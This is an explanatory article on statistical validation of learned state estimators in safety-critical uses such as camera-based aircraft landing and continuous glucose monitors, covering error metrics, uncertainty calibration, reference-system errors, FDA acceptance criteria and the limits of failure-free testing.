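# Statistical Validation of Learned State Estimators in Safety-Critical Systems

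## What is a learned state estimator, and what must be shown about it?

A state estimator is a component that estimates a system's state from sensor data. The *state* is the set of quantities that describe the system's condition at a given moment, such as an aircraft's position and speed or the charge left in a battery. Sensors rarely measure these quantities directly. A camera records brightness and a battery's electronics record volts and amperes, so the number that a pilot or controller acts on has to be computed from those readings. Engineers call this computation post-processing because it happens after the sensor has taken its reading.

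An estimator is *learned* if engineers fitted its behavior to data instead of writing it down as equations. Most learned estimators are neural networks, functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. Nobody can tell from those numbers how large the network's future errors will be, so engineers treat it as a black box and judge it only by its inputs and outputs. They compare its estimates with *ground truth*, the value of the state that they accept as correct, although the instruments that supply it also have errors. Statistical validation is the process of inferring from the errors in the test what errors to expect in service. Where a wrong estimate can kill someone, the most important errors are those too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

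Learned state estimators can be used to land an aircraft by camera. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway in an image. An ordinary geometric calculation, with no learned components, then searches for the camera position and orientation that would put the corners at those points in the image.

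Batteries need an estimator because no sensor measures remaining charge. The electronics measure voltage, current and temperature, and a trained model can infer how full the battery is from the recent history of these measurements. If the estimate is too high, a driver may count on power that the vehicle doesn't have.

A continuous glucose monitor has an electrode under the skin, where a chemical reaction produces a small current that rises with the glucose concentration in the surrounding fluid. An algorithm estimates blood glucose from this current, although glucose in the fluid lags blood glucose by some minutes. If the estimate is too high, the patient or an automatic pump may deliver insulin the body does not need.

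### Derived errors and measured errors

State estimation is much older than machine learning. Its standard tool is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter alternates between predicting the new state from the old one with an equation of motion and correcting that prediction with a new measurement. The correction is larger when the measurement is more precise than the prediction.

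Suppose the predicted sideways distance from the runway's centerline has a standard deviation (a typical size of error) of 3 meters, and the measured distance has one of 4 meters. The variances, which are the squares, are 9 and 16. If the two errors are unrelated, the filter moves its estimate 9/25 of the way from the prediction to the measurement, and the variance of the result is

(9 × 16) / (9 + 16) = 5.76,

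a standard deviation of 2.4 meters, better than either source alone.

That formula doesn't use the measured distance, so an engineer can calculate the filter's error before the aircraft takes off. If the errors follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, the engineer can also calculate the chance of an error above 5 meters, which here is about 3.7 percent. As Valentin and colleagues note, the filter requires measurements with Gaussian white noise (errors unrelated from one moment to the next) of known variance. It also requires a sound equation of motion. If any of these assumptions is false, the 2.4-meter figure is wrong too, which is why engineers test Kalman filters. But they can check each assumption separately against recordings from the sensor or the aircraft.

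A neural network comes with no such list of claims, though many networks output an uncertainty with each estimate. The runway network, for example, gives a standard deviation for both coordinates of every corner. Unlike the Kalman filter's variance, these standard deviations are themselves learned, and on images unlike the training images they can be small while the error is enormous. Even on ordinary images, they need to be checked against ground truth. Valentin and colleagues compared predicted with actual errors, found the standard deviations slightly too small, and suggest enlarging them by about 20 percent for safety-critical use.

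The same gap appears further down the chain in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026), which adapts a method from satellite navigation to runway corners. The method bounds the position error even when a measurement is faulty, but it requires the probability of a fault as an input. For satellites, this probability comes from historical monitoring data. No comparable record exists for a network's corner predictions, so Bruvik and colleagues assume that every corner has the same fault probability and that faults occur independently, and they leave calibration to future work. The derivation is careful, but it depends on a fault probability that still has to be measured.

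Some researchers prefer to prove a bound on the network's error rather than measure the error. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, use the geometry of a perspective camera to design networks with certifiable error bounds for runway-relative position. Such a proof covers real images only as far as the geometric model describes them. According to the National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), existing methods for certifying a network's robustness cover narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

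### The data and the operating domain

Engineers split their data into three sets. They use the training data to fit the network's parameters, and the validation data to choose between versions of the network and decide when to stop training. They set the test data aside until the end, then use them to score the finished estimator. Showing that an estimator is safe is also called validation, but it requires the test data, not the validation data.

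The third set is needed because choosing among versions of a network also fits the result to the data used for the choice. If fifty versions are compared on the same images, the best score is partly due to luck with those images. Valentin and colleagues used 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images, and derived their 20 percent correction from the validation images. A fair test of the corrected network would need images that played no part in choosing that correction. The National Academies would go further and have a separate team, with its own data requirements, collect the verification data.

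A test result applies to the conditions that the test data represent. The *operating domain* is the set of conditions in which engineers intend the system to work. For a landing camera, these might be daylight, visibility above 5 kilometers, and paved runways with painted markings. In conventional software, a written specification defines what each component should do throughout the domain. The National Academies point out that training examples take the place of that specification for a learned component. These examples always leave gaps, because nobody can collect an image for every combination of conditions. Test sets have gaps too, so an estimator can score perfectly on data that include no wet runways at dusk, even though its domain includes them. The *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* from EASA, the European aviation regulator, lists the completeness and representativeness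 of training and verification data sets among the technology's main challenges.

### Average error and failure probability

The *alert limit* is the error beyond which an estimate is dangerous, and it depends on the operation. For a landing, it follows from how far an aircraft can be from its estimated position before it risks missing the runway.

A *failure* occurs when the error exceeds the alert limit and no warning appears. Aviation engineers call this hazardous misleading information, and Bruvik and colleagues define integrity risk as its probability. If a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks estimates during operation, catches the error and marks the system as unavailable, the crew can turn to other instruments. Too many such alarms make a system useless, but an incorrect position given without warning can lead an aircraft off the runway. The *failure probability* is the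 chance of at least one failure in a stated unit of exposure, such as a frame, an approach or an hour.

Developers usually report average error instead, but average error can rank two estimators in the wrong order. In an invented example, each of two estimators without monitors is used to fly 10,000 approaches, and each approach is scored by its largest error.

| | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
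| Error in an ordinary approach | 0.4 m | 1.0 m |
| Approaches with an error above 5 m | 10 (20 m each) | 1 (6 m) |
| Average error | 0.42 m | 1.00 m |
| Observed failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Estimator A has less than half the average error of estimator B but fails ten times as often. A still looks better if we square the errors before averaging, which is the usual way to penalize large ones. Its root-mean-square error is 0.75 meters, compared with 1.00 for B.

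Standard training tends to produce estimators like A. Learning algorithms traditionally minimize the average loss over the training set, which, according to the National Academies, sacrifices accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones. They conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards partly because the underlying statistical assumptions discount rare events. Their report also describes cost-sensitive learning, a remedy that gives more weight to errors in dangerous scenarios, but someone must first identify those scenarios.

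The runway network shows that a small average error does not rule out large errors on individual images. With the architecture that Valentin and colleagues propose, the average error on validation images was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the version. But they show an image for which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 meters closer than it is. No possible aircraft position fits a runway of that shape, so their consistency check could flag the image, and the error would then not count as a failure under the definition above.

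### Where one in a billion comes from

A well-known safety target in engineering is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which guides manufacturers on how to show that aircraft systems are safe, describes the target's history. In the 1960s, British regulators preparing to certify Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours. They estimated that roughly a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, so they allowed those systems one in ten million hours. Checking every hazard against this combined limit proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each a limit of one failure in a billion hours.

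Two of the three numbers in that chain are round guesses. The target is best read as a share of a budget, and the FAA does not present it as an accident-rate goal. The FAA has kept the value because aircraft designed under it and the accompanying non-numerical rules have had an acceptable service record. Much of the protection comes from those rules. Under them, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, whatever its probability, and meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

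The allowed failure rate rises by a factor of a hundred with each step down in severity. A *hazardous* failure, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, should occur at most about once in ten million flight hours. A *major* failure, which may cause injuries or overload the crew, should occur at most about once in a hundred thousand flight hours.

These figures can be interpreted only with their units. Suppose a failure can occur only during landing and has a probability of one in ten million per flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that is one in a hundred million per hour, but over a one-hour flight it is one in ten million per hour. The landing is equally dangerous in both cases. To keep flight length from lowering the figure for failures that matter only in one phase of flight, the FAA's guidance has the manufacturer compute the probability per flight and divide by one hour,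 however long the flight lasts.

### The running example

The later arguments use an invented example, a camera-based estimator that computes an aircraft's position relative to the runway during the last 60 seconds before touchdown. It produces one estimate for each camera frame, at 30 frames a second, so one approach yields 1,800 estimates. The alert limit is 5 meters. The developers have flown 1,000 test approaches with an onboard reference system supplying ground truth. Their target is at most one failure in ten million approaches.

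With one approach per flight, the target matches the FAA's figure for hazardous failures. If a wrong position led directly to a crash, the failure would be classed as catastrophic and the target would be a hundred times stricter. The right class depends on how the autopilot and the crew respond to a wrong position.

The same target gives very different numbers in other units. An hour of operation contains 60 approaches, so one failure in ten million approaches is six in a million operating hours. The conversion to frames depends on how failures cluster. If every failure affected a single frame and no approach had more than one failure, the target would allow one bad frame in 18 billion. Under the same assumptions, a developer who promised one bad frame in ten million would be allowing a failure about every 5,600 approaches, which could mean one every few weeks at a busy airport.

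The test produced 1.8 million frames, or 16 hours and 40 minutes of video. The target is set per approach, and the test covered one ten-thousandth of the number of approaches in which the target allows a single failure.

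## How is an estimator compared with the truth?

The developers of the landing camera first have to turn 1.8 million frames into a list of errors, and the choices they make in doing so can change an error by several meters. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) organizes the literature by metrics, test scenarios and reference data. For a landing test, developers have to choose all three and decide how to align the estimator's recording with the reference system's.

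### From flights to errors

The developers start the campaign by using the operating domain to decide how many approaches to fly by day, at dusk, in rain and toward a low sun. This mix affects the overall score because the score is a weighted average. If errors above 2 meters occur in 1 percent of daytime approaches and 10 percent of dusk approaches, a test with one approach in ten at dusk and the rest by day gives an overall rate of 1.9 percent. At an airport with three landings in ten at dusk, the rate would be 3.7 percent.

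Developers who know how often each condition occurs in service can reweight their results. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) describes such a method for testing car sensors on a proving ground. The method requires engineers to know and measure the main influences in advance, and it captures interactions between them only to a limited extent. Representative drives in ordinary traffic also include the unknown influences, but ground truth is much harder to obtain there.

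During each approach, onboard computers record the images, estimates and reference positions with time stamps. At 70 meters a second, a clock difference of 50 milliseconds shifts the position along the runway by 3.5 meters, most of the 5-meter alert limit. The developers should measure the clock difference separately, because aligning the recordings to minimize the errors also removes the estimator's own delay from the results. If an estimate arrives 100 milliseconds after the camera took the image, the aircraft has moved another 7 meters, and an autopilot that treats the estimate as current will be wrong by that much. The developers also have to decide whether to score an estimate against the position when the camera took the image or when the autopilot received the result.

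The two recordings must also refer to the same point on the aircraft. If the reference antenna sits 10 meters behind the camera and a crosswind makes the aircraft fly with its nose 5 degrees off the runway's direction, their positions across the runway differ by 0.9 meters. Without a correction, this offset will appear as estimator error.

After alignment, the signed error for each coordinate is the estimate minus the reference value. The developers should fix the measures, limits and exclusion rules before they see any errors, because a team that has seen the results can usually find a reason to discard the worst approach. The rules also have to cover frames without an estimate, or an estimator could improve its score by giving no estimate for difficult images.

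Developers may also need a rule for how long an error must last before it counts. In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) let the analyst decide which errors are relevant to safety, since that depends on the function that uses the sensor. They note that driver-assistance functions react only to information that stays consistent over several measurement cycles, so an error in a single cycle typically does no harm. A landing autopilot may behave the same way, but its developers would have to show this before ignoring single bad frames.

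### What each measure shows and hides

Suppose the sideways errors in the test average 0.6 meters to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.8 meters, and none exceeds 4.2 meters. Now suppose that in one of the 1,000 approaches the estimator is instead wrong by 12 meters to the right throughout.

| Measure | Without the bad approach | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (average signed error) | 0.60 m | 0.61 m |
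| Root-mean-square error | 1.00 m | 1.07 m |
| 95th percentile of error size | 1.9 m | 1.9 m |
| 99th percentile of error size | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| Largest error | 4.2 m | 12 m |
| Approaches with an error above 5 m | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |

Four of the six measures barely react to an approach that could have put the aircraft off the runway.

*Bias* is still useful because engineers can subtract an offset that is the same everywhere. But errors in opposite directions cancel. An estimator that is 1 meter too far left in morning light and 1 meter too far right in evening light has no bias over the whole day, and no single correction will help it. The *root-mean-square error* combines bias and spread. Its square is the bias squared plus the variance, so a bias of 0.6 meters and a standard deviation of 0.8 meters give an error of 1.0 meter (0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00). An unbiased estimator with a standard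 deviation of 1.0 meter has the same root-mean-square error, but its errors may partly average out during an approach, while a constant offset does not.

A *percentile* is the error size that a given share of frames does not exceed. It does not measure how large the errors are in the remaining frames. Even the 99.9th percentile leaves out 1,800 of the 1.8 million frames, which is as many as one full approach contains.

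The *largest error* does reveal the bad approach. But it can only grow as the test gets longer, so a team can keep it small by flying less. It also depends on a single event, which may turn out to be a fault in the reference.

The *share beyond the alert limit* is the measure closest to the failure probability, provided that the developers count approaches, since neighboring frames tend to fail together. In most tests the count is zero, and a zero doesn't distinguish an estimator whose errors stayed below 1 meter from one that came within a hand's width of the limit. (Whether the smaller errors can be used to predict the larger ones is a separate problem.)

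Other fields use different measures. According to Freckmann, Pleus and colleagues, researchers have mainly assessed continuous glucose monitors by the mean absolute relative difference, the average size of the error as a percentage of the reference value. Like any average, it can hide occasional large errors.

### Checking a stated uncertainty

Developers can also use the test errors to check whether an estimator's stated standard deviations are right. To measure *coverage*, they count how often an interval around each estimate contains the reference value. If the errors are Gaussian, an interval of 1.96 standard deviations on either side should contain it 95 percent of the time. To compute the *normalized squared error*, they divide each error by its stated standard deviation and square the result, which should average 1.

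If an estimator gives a standard deviation of 1.0 meter when the real one is 1.2 meters, the average normalized squared error is 1.44 and coverage falls from 95 to about 90 percent. Enlarging the standard deviation by 20 percent, as Valentin and colleagues suggest for their runway network, would correct an error of that size.

Average normalized squared error and coverage are sensitive to different faults. If the standard deviations are correct over 10,000 frames, replacing one error with an error of 100 standard deviations doubles the average normalized squared error from 1 to 2, but changes coverage by at most 0.01 percentage points.

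An estimator can also pass both checks and still be badly overconfident in some conditions. Suppose it always reports a standard deviation of 1.0 meter, but the real value is 0.5 meters by day and 1.32 meters at dusk, with equal numbers of frames from each. The average normalized squared error is 1, as it should be, and overall coverage is an acceptable 93 percent, but coverage at dusk is only 86 percent. The developers therefore have to repeat the checks for each condition they care about.

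For an estimate with *d* coordinates, the normalized squared error is

eᵀ P⁻¹ e,

where *e* is the list of errors and *P* is the covariance matrix, a table of the stated variances and of how the errors vary together. Its average should be *d*. Suppose an estimator gives 1 meter for both sideways position and height and treats the two errors as unrelated, when in fact they are always equal. The average is still 2, so this check misses the mistake. Coverage of the 95 percent ellipse drops to about 92 percent, a small sign of a large error in the model. The National Academies describe the Gaussian distribution over several coordinates as a pragmatic choice that often fits the predictions poorly, and they describe current calibration of more complex uncertainties as ad hoc.

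The National Academies point out that calibration also has to hold in the conditions met after deployment. Good calibration at 95 percent does not ensure good calibration at the alert limit. A Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 1 meter predicts an error above 5 meters about once in 1.7 million frames. A coverage check at 95 percent tests the middle of that curve, which may still be quite wrong at 5 meters.

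### When the reference is wrong

A measured error is the estimator's error minus the reference system's error. If the two are independent, their variances add. With measured errors of 1.0 meter standard deviation and a reference of 0.3 meters, the estimator's own standard deviation is

√(1.0² − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95 meters.

The correction is small, and ignoring it errs on the safe side. However, if the estimator's errors are correlated with the reference's, the correction can go the other way. Suppose the developers trained the network on positions from the same type of satellite receiver that now serves as the reference, giving the two errors a correlation of 0.5. Part of the estimator's error then cancels in the subtraction, and its real standard deviation is about 1.12 meters, larger than the measured value. An offset in the reference also enters the measured bias in full, and more flights will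 not reduce it.

Gross faults in the reference matter far more when the failures being measured are rare. Suppose the reference is wrong by more than 5 meters in one approach out of 10,000. Over ten million approaches, a perfect estimator would differ from it by that much about 1,000 times, when the target allows one failure. The team would have to investigate every discrepancy, because assuming that the reference was at fault would also dismiss any real failures.

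Agreement is less informative than it looks, too. A failure of the estimator either produces a disagreement or coincides with a fault in the reference that hides it. Therefore

P(estimator wrong) ≤ P(the two disagree) + P(both wrong).

If faults in the two systems were independent, the last term would be negligible, at one in ten million times one in 10,000, or one in a hundred billion. But comparing the systems cannot show that their faults are independent, because a wrong runway coordinate in a shared database would cause the same error in both. Without further evidence, the best upper bound on how often both are wrong is the reference's own error rate, one in 10,000 approaches. That bound is a thousand times the target, even if the two systems never disagree.

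The further evidence has to come from outside the pair of estimate and reference. The developers could add a second reference that works on a different principle, such as a laser tracker on the ground, or reject reference positions that an aircraft could not have reached from the previous position. A test of 1,000 approaches has only about a 10 percent chance of including at least one of these reference faults, so the developers may never discover the problem.

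Human labels raise the same difficulty. Berk and colleagues (2018) report that developers who field-test car sensors rely on high-performance reference sensors and in part on manual labeling. If each pixel of a landing camera covers 0.02 degrees, a label that is off by one pixel at a distance of 3 kilometers is off by about a meter. Labelers also sometimes mark the wrong object. A second labeler catches slips of attention, but both labelers look at the same image that the network used, so when fog hides the end of the runway from the network, they can't see it either.

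### A complete regulated case

The US rules for glucose monitors are an example of a full set of acceptance criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets conditions, called special controls, for monitors that can send their readings to other devices, including automatic insulin pumps. It first applied these conditions in 2018 and published them as a regulation in *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022).

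The manufacturer must run a clinical study that represents the intended users and the monitor's whole measuring range. Staff draw blood while the monitor is running, and a laboratory method accepted by the FDA provides the reference value. For each band of readings, the manufacturer calculates the share within a set tolerance of the blood value. The requirement applies to the lower 95 percent confidence bound on that share. The procedure for computing this bound gives a value at or below the true share in at least 95 percent of repeated studies.

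The last column of the table gives results for one glucose monitor, the Dexcom G7 15 Day, from FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. Dexcom tested the monitor's new glucose algorithm on 130 adults, comparing 20,255 readings with paired blood glucose values. Glucose is in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL).

| Monitor reading | Tolerance | Lower bound must exceed | G7 15 Day: observed share (lower bound) |
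|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | ±15 mg/dL | 85% | 93.2% (89.3%) |
| Below 70 | ±40 mg/dL | 98% | 99.5% (98.8%) |
| 70 to 180 | ±15% | 70% | 85.4% (83.0%) |
| 70 to 180 | ±40% | 99% | 99.7% (99.4%) |
| Above 180 | ±15% | 80% | 88.9% (85.4%) |
| Above 180 | ±40% | 99% | 99.9% (99.8%) |
| Whole range | ±20% | 87% | 93.7% (92.0%) |

Summaries of the regulation can easily omit the confidence bound. *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems* gives the first requirement as at least 85 percent of values within 15 mg/dL. A small study with an observed share of 86 percent would meet that version of the requirement but fail the regulation's, because its lower confidence bound would be below 85 percent.

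Two further rules cover readings that would lead to the opposite of the right treatment. When the monitor reads below 70 mg/dL, no blood glucose value in the study may be above 180 mg/dL, and when it reads above 180, none may be below 70. The regulation also limits errors in the trend. At most 1 percent of readings may indicate a rise faster than 1 mg/dL per minute while blood glucose is actually falling faster than 2, and the same limit applies in the other direction. The regulation attaches no confidence bound to any of these four rules.

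The bands group results by the monitor's reading, which is the number the patient sees. The G7's average error was −8.3 mg/dL for monitor readings below 54, but +5.0 mg/dL for blood values below 54. The sign changes because sorting by the reading collects cases in which the monitor erred downward, while sorting by the blood value collects cases in which it erred upward. Wide bands also hide differences in accuracy within them. The band below 70 passed as a whole, although only 79.0 percent of the 286 readings below 54 were within 15 mg/dL. The FDA has no separate pass mark for readings below 54 but requires the label to describe their accuracy.

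Accuracy figures are also a poor guide to how well alarms work. With the low-glucose alarm set at 55 mg/dL, 53.0 percent of the G7's alarms were false, and it missed 17.4 percent of low-glucose events, even with a 15-minute margin on either side.

Criteria of this kind can miss errors that occur in much less than one percent of readings. Even an error rate of one percent matters when readings are frequent. The G7 sends one every five minutes, or 288 a day, so a monitor that was within 40 percent of the blood value 99 percent of the time could still be off by more than that about three times a day. The rules against opposite readings allow no exceptions, but they apply only to the pairs in the study. If one low reading in 10,000 came with a blood value above 180, the 2,192 low readings in the G7 study would have had only about a 20 percent chance of including one.

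For this device, percent-level evidence may be adequate. Under the FDA's conditions of use, patients should judge by trends and several successive readings, and check with a blood meter when symptoms and readings disagree. A landing does not allow the same tolerance for individual errors, and a 99 percent per-frame criterion for the runway estimator would allow 18 bad frames in an average approach.

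The reference may also be biased. Glucose levels in fingertip and venous blood can differ systematically by 5 to 10 percent, and *Improving the Bias of Comparator Methods in Analytical Performance Assessments Through Recalibration* (2024) reports relevant systematic differences between laboratory analyzers. The paper proposes recalibrating the reference values afterward against a more authoritative method or material. The analyzer used in the G7 study, the YSI 2300, has since left the market. In *Comparability Evaluation of Three Benchtop Glucose Analyzers*, researchers tested three other analyzers on 100 plasma samples, using the YSI 2300 as the reference. Any offset in the YSI 2300 would therefore appear as error in a more accurate analyzer.

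### Comparing sensors when there is no reference

Sometimes the truth becomes available later. The National Academies give the example of a system that predicts the paths of cars and pedestrians and can observe their real paths within seconds. When no such check is available, developers can compare several sensors with one another.

Eighteen people in the G7 study wore two monitors at once, and the readings differed by 9.0 percent on average. If the monitors had independent errors of similar size, each would have an average error of about 6.4 percent, because the difference would be √2 times as large as one monitor's error. The average error measured against the laboratory analyzer was about 8 percent. The comparison between these two figures is rough, because the analyzer also has errors and the readings come from different people and times. Errors that both monitors share, such as the lag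 behind blood glucose, would produce the same kind of gap, because they cancel when one monitor is compared with the other.

With three estimators, it is possible to work out a separate error for each. Suppose a camera, a satellite receiver and a radio beam all give the aircraft's sideways position, with independent errors whose variances are 1.00, 0.25 and 0.64 square meters. The variance of the difference between any two is the sum of their variances:

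- camera and satellite: 1.25
- camera and radio: 1.64
- satellite and radio: 0.89

The developers can observe these three numbers without knowing the true position. Adding the first two, subtracting the third and halving the result gives (1.25 + 1.64 − 0.89) / 2 = 1.00, the camera's variance. The same arithmetic gives the other two variances.

Suppose the camera network learned from satellite positions and picked up some of their errors, so the two share an error component with a variance of 0.20. That component cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the variance of their difference falls to 0.85. The calculation now gives the satellite receiver a variance of 0.05, or a standard deviation of 0.22 meters instead of the true 0.50. It also underestimates the camera's error and overestimates the radio beam's. An analyst could not detect the problem from the three observed numbers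 alone.

Berk and colleagues (2018) apply the idea to car sensors that report whether an object is present. Members of the group describe the method at length in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (2019). Three sensors can produce eight patterns of yes and no, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers. If the sensors err independently, there are also seven unknowns: how often an object is present, and each sensor's chances of detecting a real object and of reporting one that isn't there. The seven numbers are enough to find the unknowns if the sensors are right more often than wrong, but none are left over to test whether the sensors err independently.

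Berk and colleagues therefore add parameters for dependence between the sensors and estimate all the parameters together. They say the method finds the correct error rates as long as the model of dependence is adequate, and they call for further research on that dependence. The method is attractive because customers' cars could supply the data, in far more varied situations than a test fleet would meet.

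In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried the approach on driving data from Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars. With some parameter settings, their estimates were close to the sensors' reliabilities, but the results were not robust to changes in the settings. Without ground truth, a developer would have no obvious way to tell which settings give accurate estimates.

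## How much does a test without failures prove?

Suppose the reference system is perfect and the landing camera completes all 1,000 test approaches without a failure. Its failure probability may still be above zero. An estimator that fails once in 1,000 approaches on average has a 37 percent chance of completing the test without a failure.

### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the failure probability per approach, and assume for now that the approaches are independent trials. (Real approaches often aren't, which weakens the evidence.) Each approach succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all *n* succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the smaller this chance becomes. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which it has dropped to 5 percent:

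(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true failure probability were above this bound, more than 95 percent of such tests would include at least one failure. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. For 1,000 approaches, the exact formula gives 0.299 percent and 3/n gives 0.3 percent.

The target is one failure in ten million approaches, so the developers would need about 30 million approaches without a failure to show that the estimator meets it. A test of 1,000 approaches provides very little evidence, because an estimator that exactly meets the target has a 99.99 percent chance of passing without a failure, and one that fails a thousand times as often still has a 90 percent chance.

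Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent makes a failure-free test about 50 percent longer, while reducing the allowed failure probability by a factor of ten makes it ten times longer. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, list the failure-free records that would support the reliability levels in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The required number of trials is 3 divided by the allowed failure probability for 95 percent confidence, and 4.6 divided by it for 99 percent.

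Failures during the test raise the bound only moderately. After one failure, the analyst looks for the p at which the chance of at most one failure is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

| Failures in the test | Upper bound from 1,000 approaches | Approaches needed to support the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 30 million |
| 1 | 0.47% | 47 million |
| 2 | 0.63% | 63 million |

If the landing camera's estimator met its target, the chance of any failure in 1,000 approaches would be one in 10,000. Even one failure would therefore be strong evidence that it misses the target. But 1,000 approaches are too few for a test without failures to support the target.

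A test of 30 million approaches would also reject many good estimators. An estimator that exactly meets the target would fail three times on average and have only a 5 percent chance of finishing without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, its failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the target. The developers could plan a longer test that allows a few failures, but they have to set the length and the number of failures allowed before they start.

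According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the formula applies only if the testers detect every failure and define a trial sensibly. If the reference system exposes only four failures out of five, the bound from 1,000 clean approaches rises from 0.3 to 0.375 percent. In a scenario they call common, a client wants to convert logs of about a hundred million failure-free hours of an operating system directly into a reliability level. But one trial of an operating system is a whole run from start-up to shutdown, including every input and its timing, and such a run almost never repeats. They see no practical way to show that future runs will follow the same distribution as the logged ones. An approach to a runway is a more natural trial, although a change in conditions can invalidate that record too.

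### A million years of testing

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli applied this kind of arithmetic to flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They were writing about conventional programs, but their argument carries over to neural networks because they judged the programs only by their inputs and outputs.

In their model, a control program receives *K* inputs an hour, and each has the same small probability *p* of producing a failure. The program itself may be entirely deterministic. The randomness comes from the environment, which determines when a troublesome input will arrive. Over *t* hours, the probability of at least one failure is

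1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp).

Butler and Finelli take as their example a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this limit runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testing several copies at once shortens the wait:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
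| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these durations are too short, because one failure is too little evidence to estimate the rate well. Suppose the testers stop at the first failure and set the pass mark so that they reject only 5 percent of systems that meet the limit. They then have a more than 50 percent chance of accepting a system whose failure rate is ten times the limit. Waiting for three failures cuts that risk to about 1 percent, but the test then takes 342 years, even with 10,000 copies.

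At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour mission contains 360,000 inputs, so the same limit is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

The calculation has an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input an hour needs about 32 years of testing, one that receives an input a day needs 16 months, and one that receives an input a month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli doubt that this helps with real-time control, because flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, systems with less frequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and testers also have to check every answer.

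*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated setup at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 test cases per second on each processor core. At that rate, a 32-core machine would take under eight minutes to run the 4.61 million failure-free tests needed to show, with 99 percent confidence, that the failure probability is at most one in a million. Within a day, the same machine could try every possible input of a small program, such as one that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags (about 134 million combinations).

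Neither version of the exception applies to a landing camera. A grayscale image of one million pixels has 256^1,000,000 possible values, too many to test. Computers can replay recorded images faster than the aircraft flew, but replaying them adds no new approaches. If ten aircraft each flew ten test approaches a day, 30 million approaches would take about 820 years.

Testing can support less strict targets. The computer-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, according to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000). About 3,000 demands without a failure support that figure at 95 percent confidence, and engineers tested the system's software statistically after it was licensed.

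Ashmore argues that even rough figures help engineers decide what to improve. Suppose a program and a mechanical device back each other up. The device has a failure probability of 1 in 100, and another part has a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. Engineers who treat the program as practically perfect will work on the other part. But if the evidence supports only a failure probability of 1 in 100 for the program, the program and device could fail together 1 time in 10,000, assuming independent failures, and the engineers should improve that pair first.

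Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined the same limits in another 1993 paper. Ladkin and Littlewood call the two papers canonical and report that statistical evaluation alone rarely establishes adequate confidence in safety software. Engineers usually also need to know how the software works and what requirements it was designed to meet.

### Why fixing faults doesn't shorten the test

Developers usually run a program until it fails, correct the fault and run it again, rather than test one finished version for years. A *reliability-growth model* fits a trend to the times between failures, or to the failure rates of successive versions, and uses it to predict the reliability of the latest version. If such a prediction were trustworthy, the whole history of debugging would count as evidence about that version.

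Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data in an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. As the testers removed six bugs from one program, its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077. A straight line through the logarithms of these values predicts that the program will meet the one-in-a-billion limit after the testers remove 23 bugs. However, finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years on average. Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

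The calculation favors the model because it assumes that the trend continues for more than ten further orders of magnitude. The data already give reason to doubt this. On the fitted line, each bug removed cuts the failure probability by a factor of about four, but the last three removals together cut it by a factor of only 3.4.

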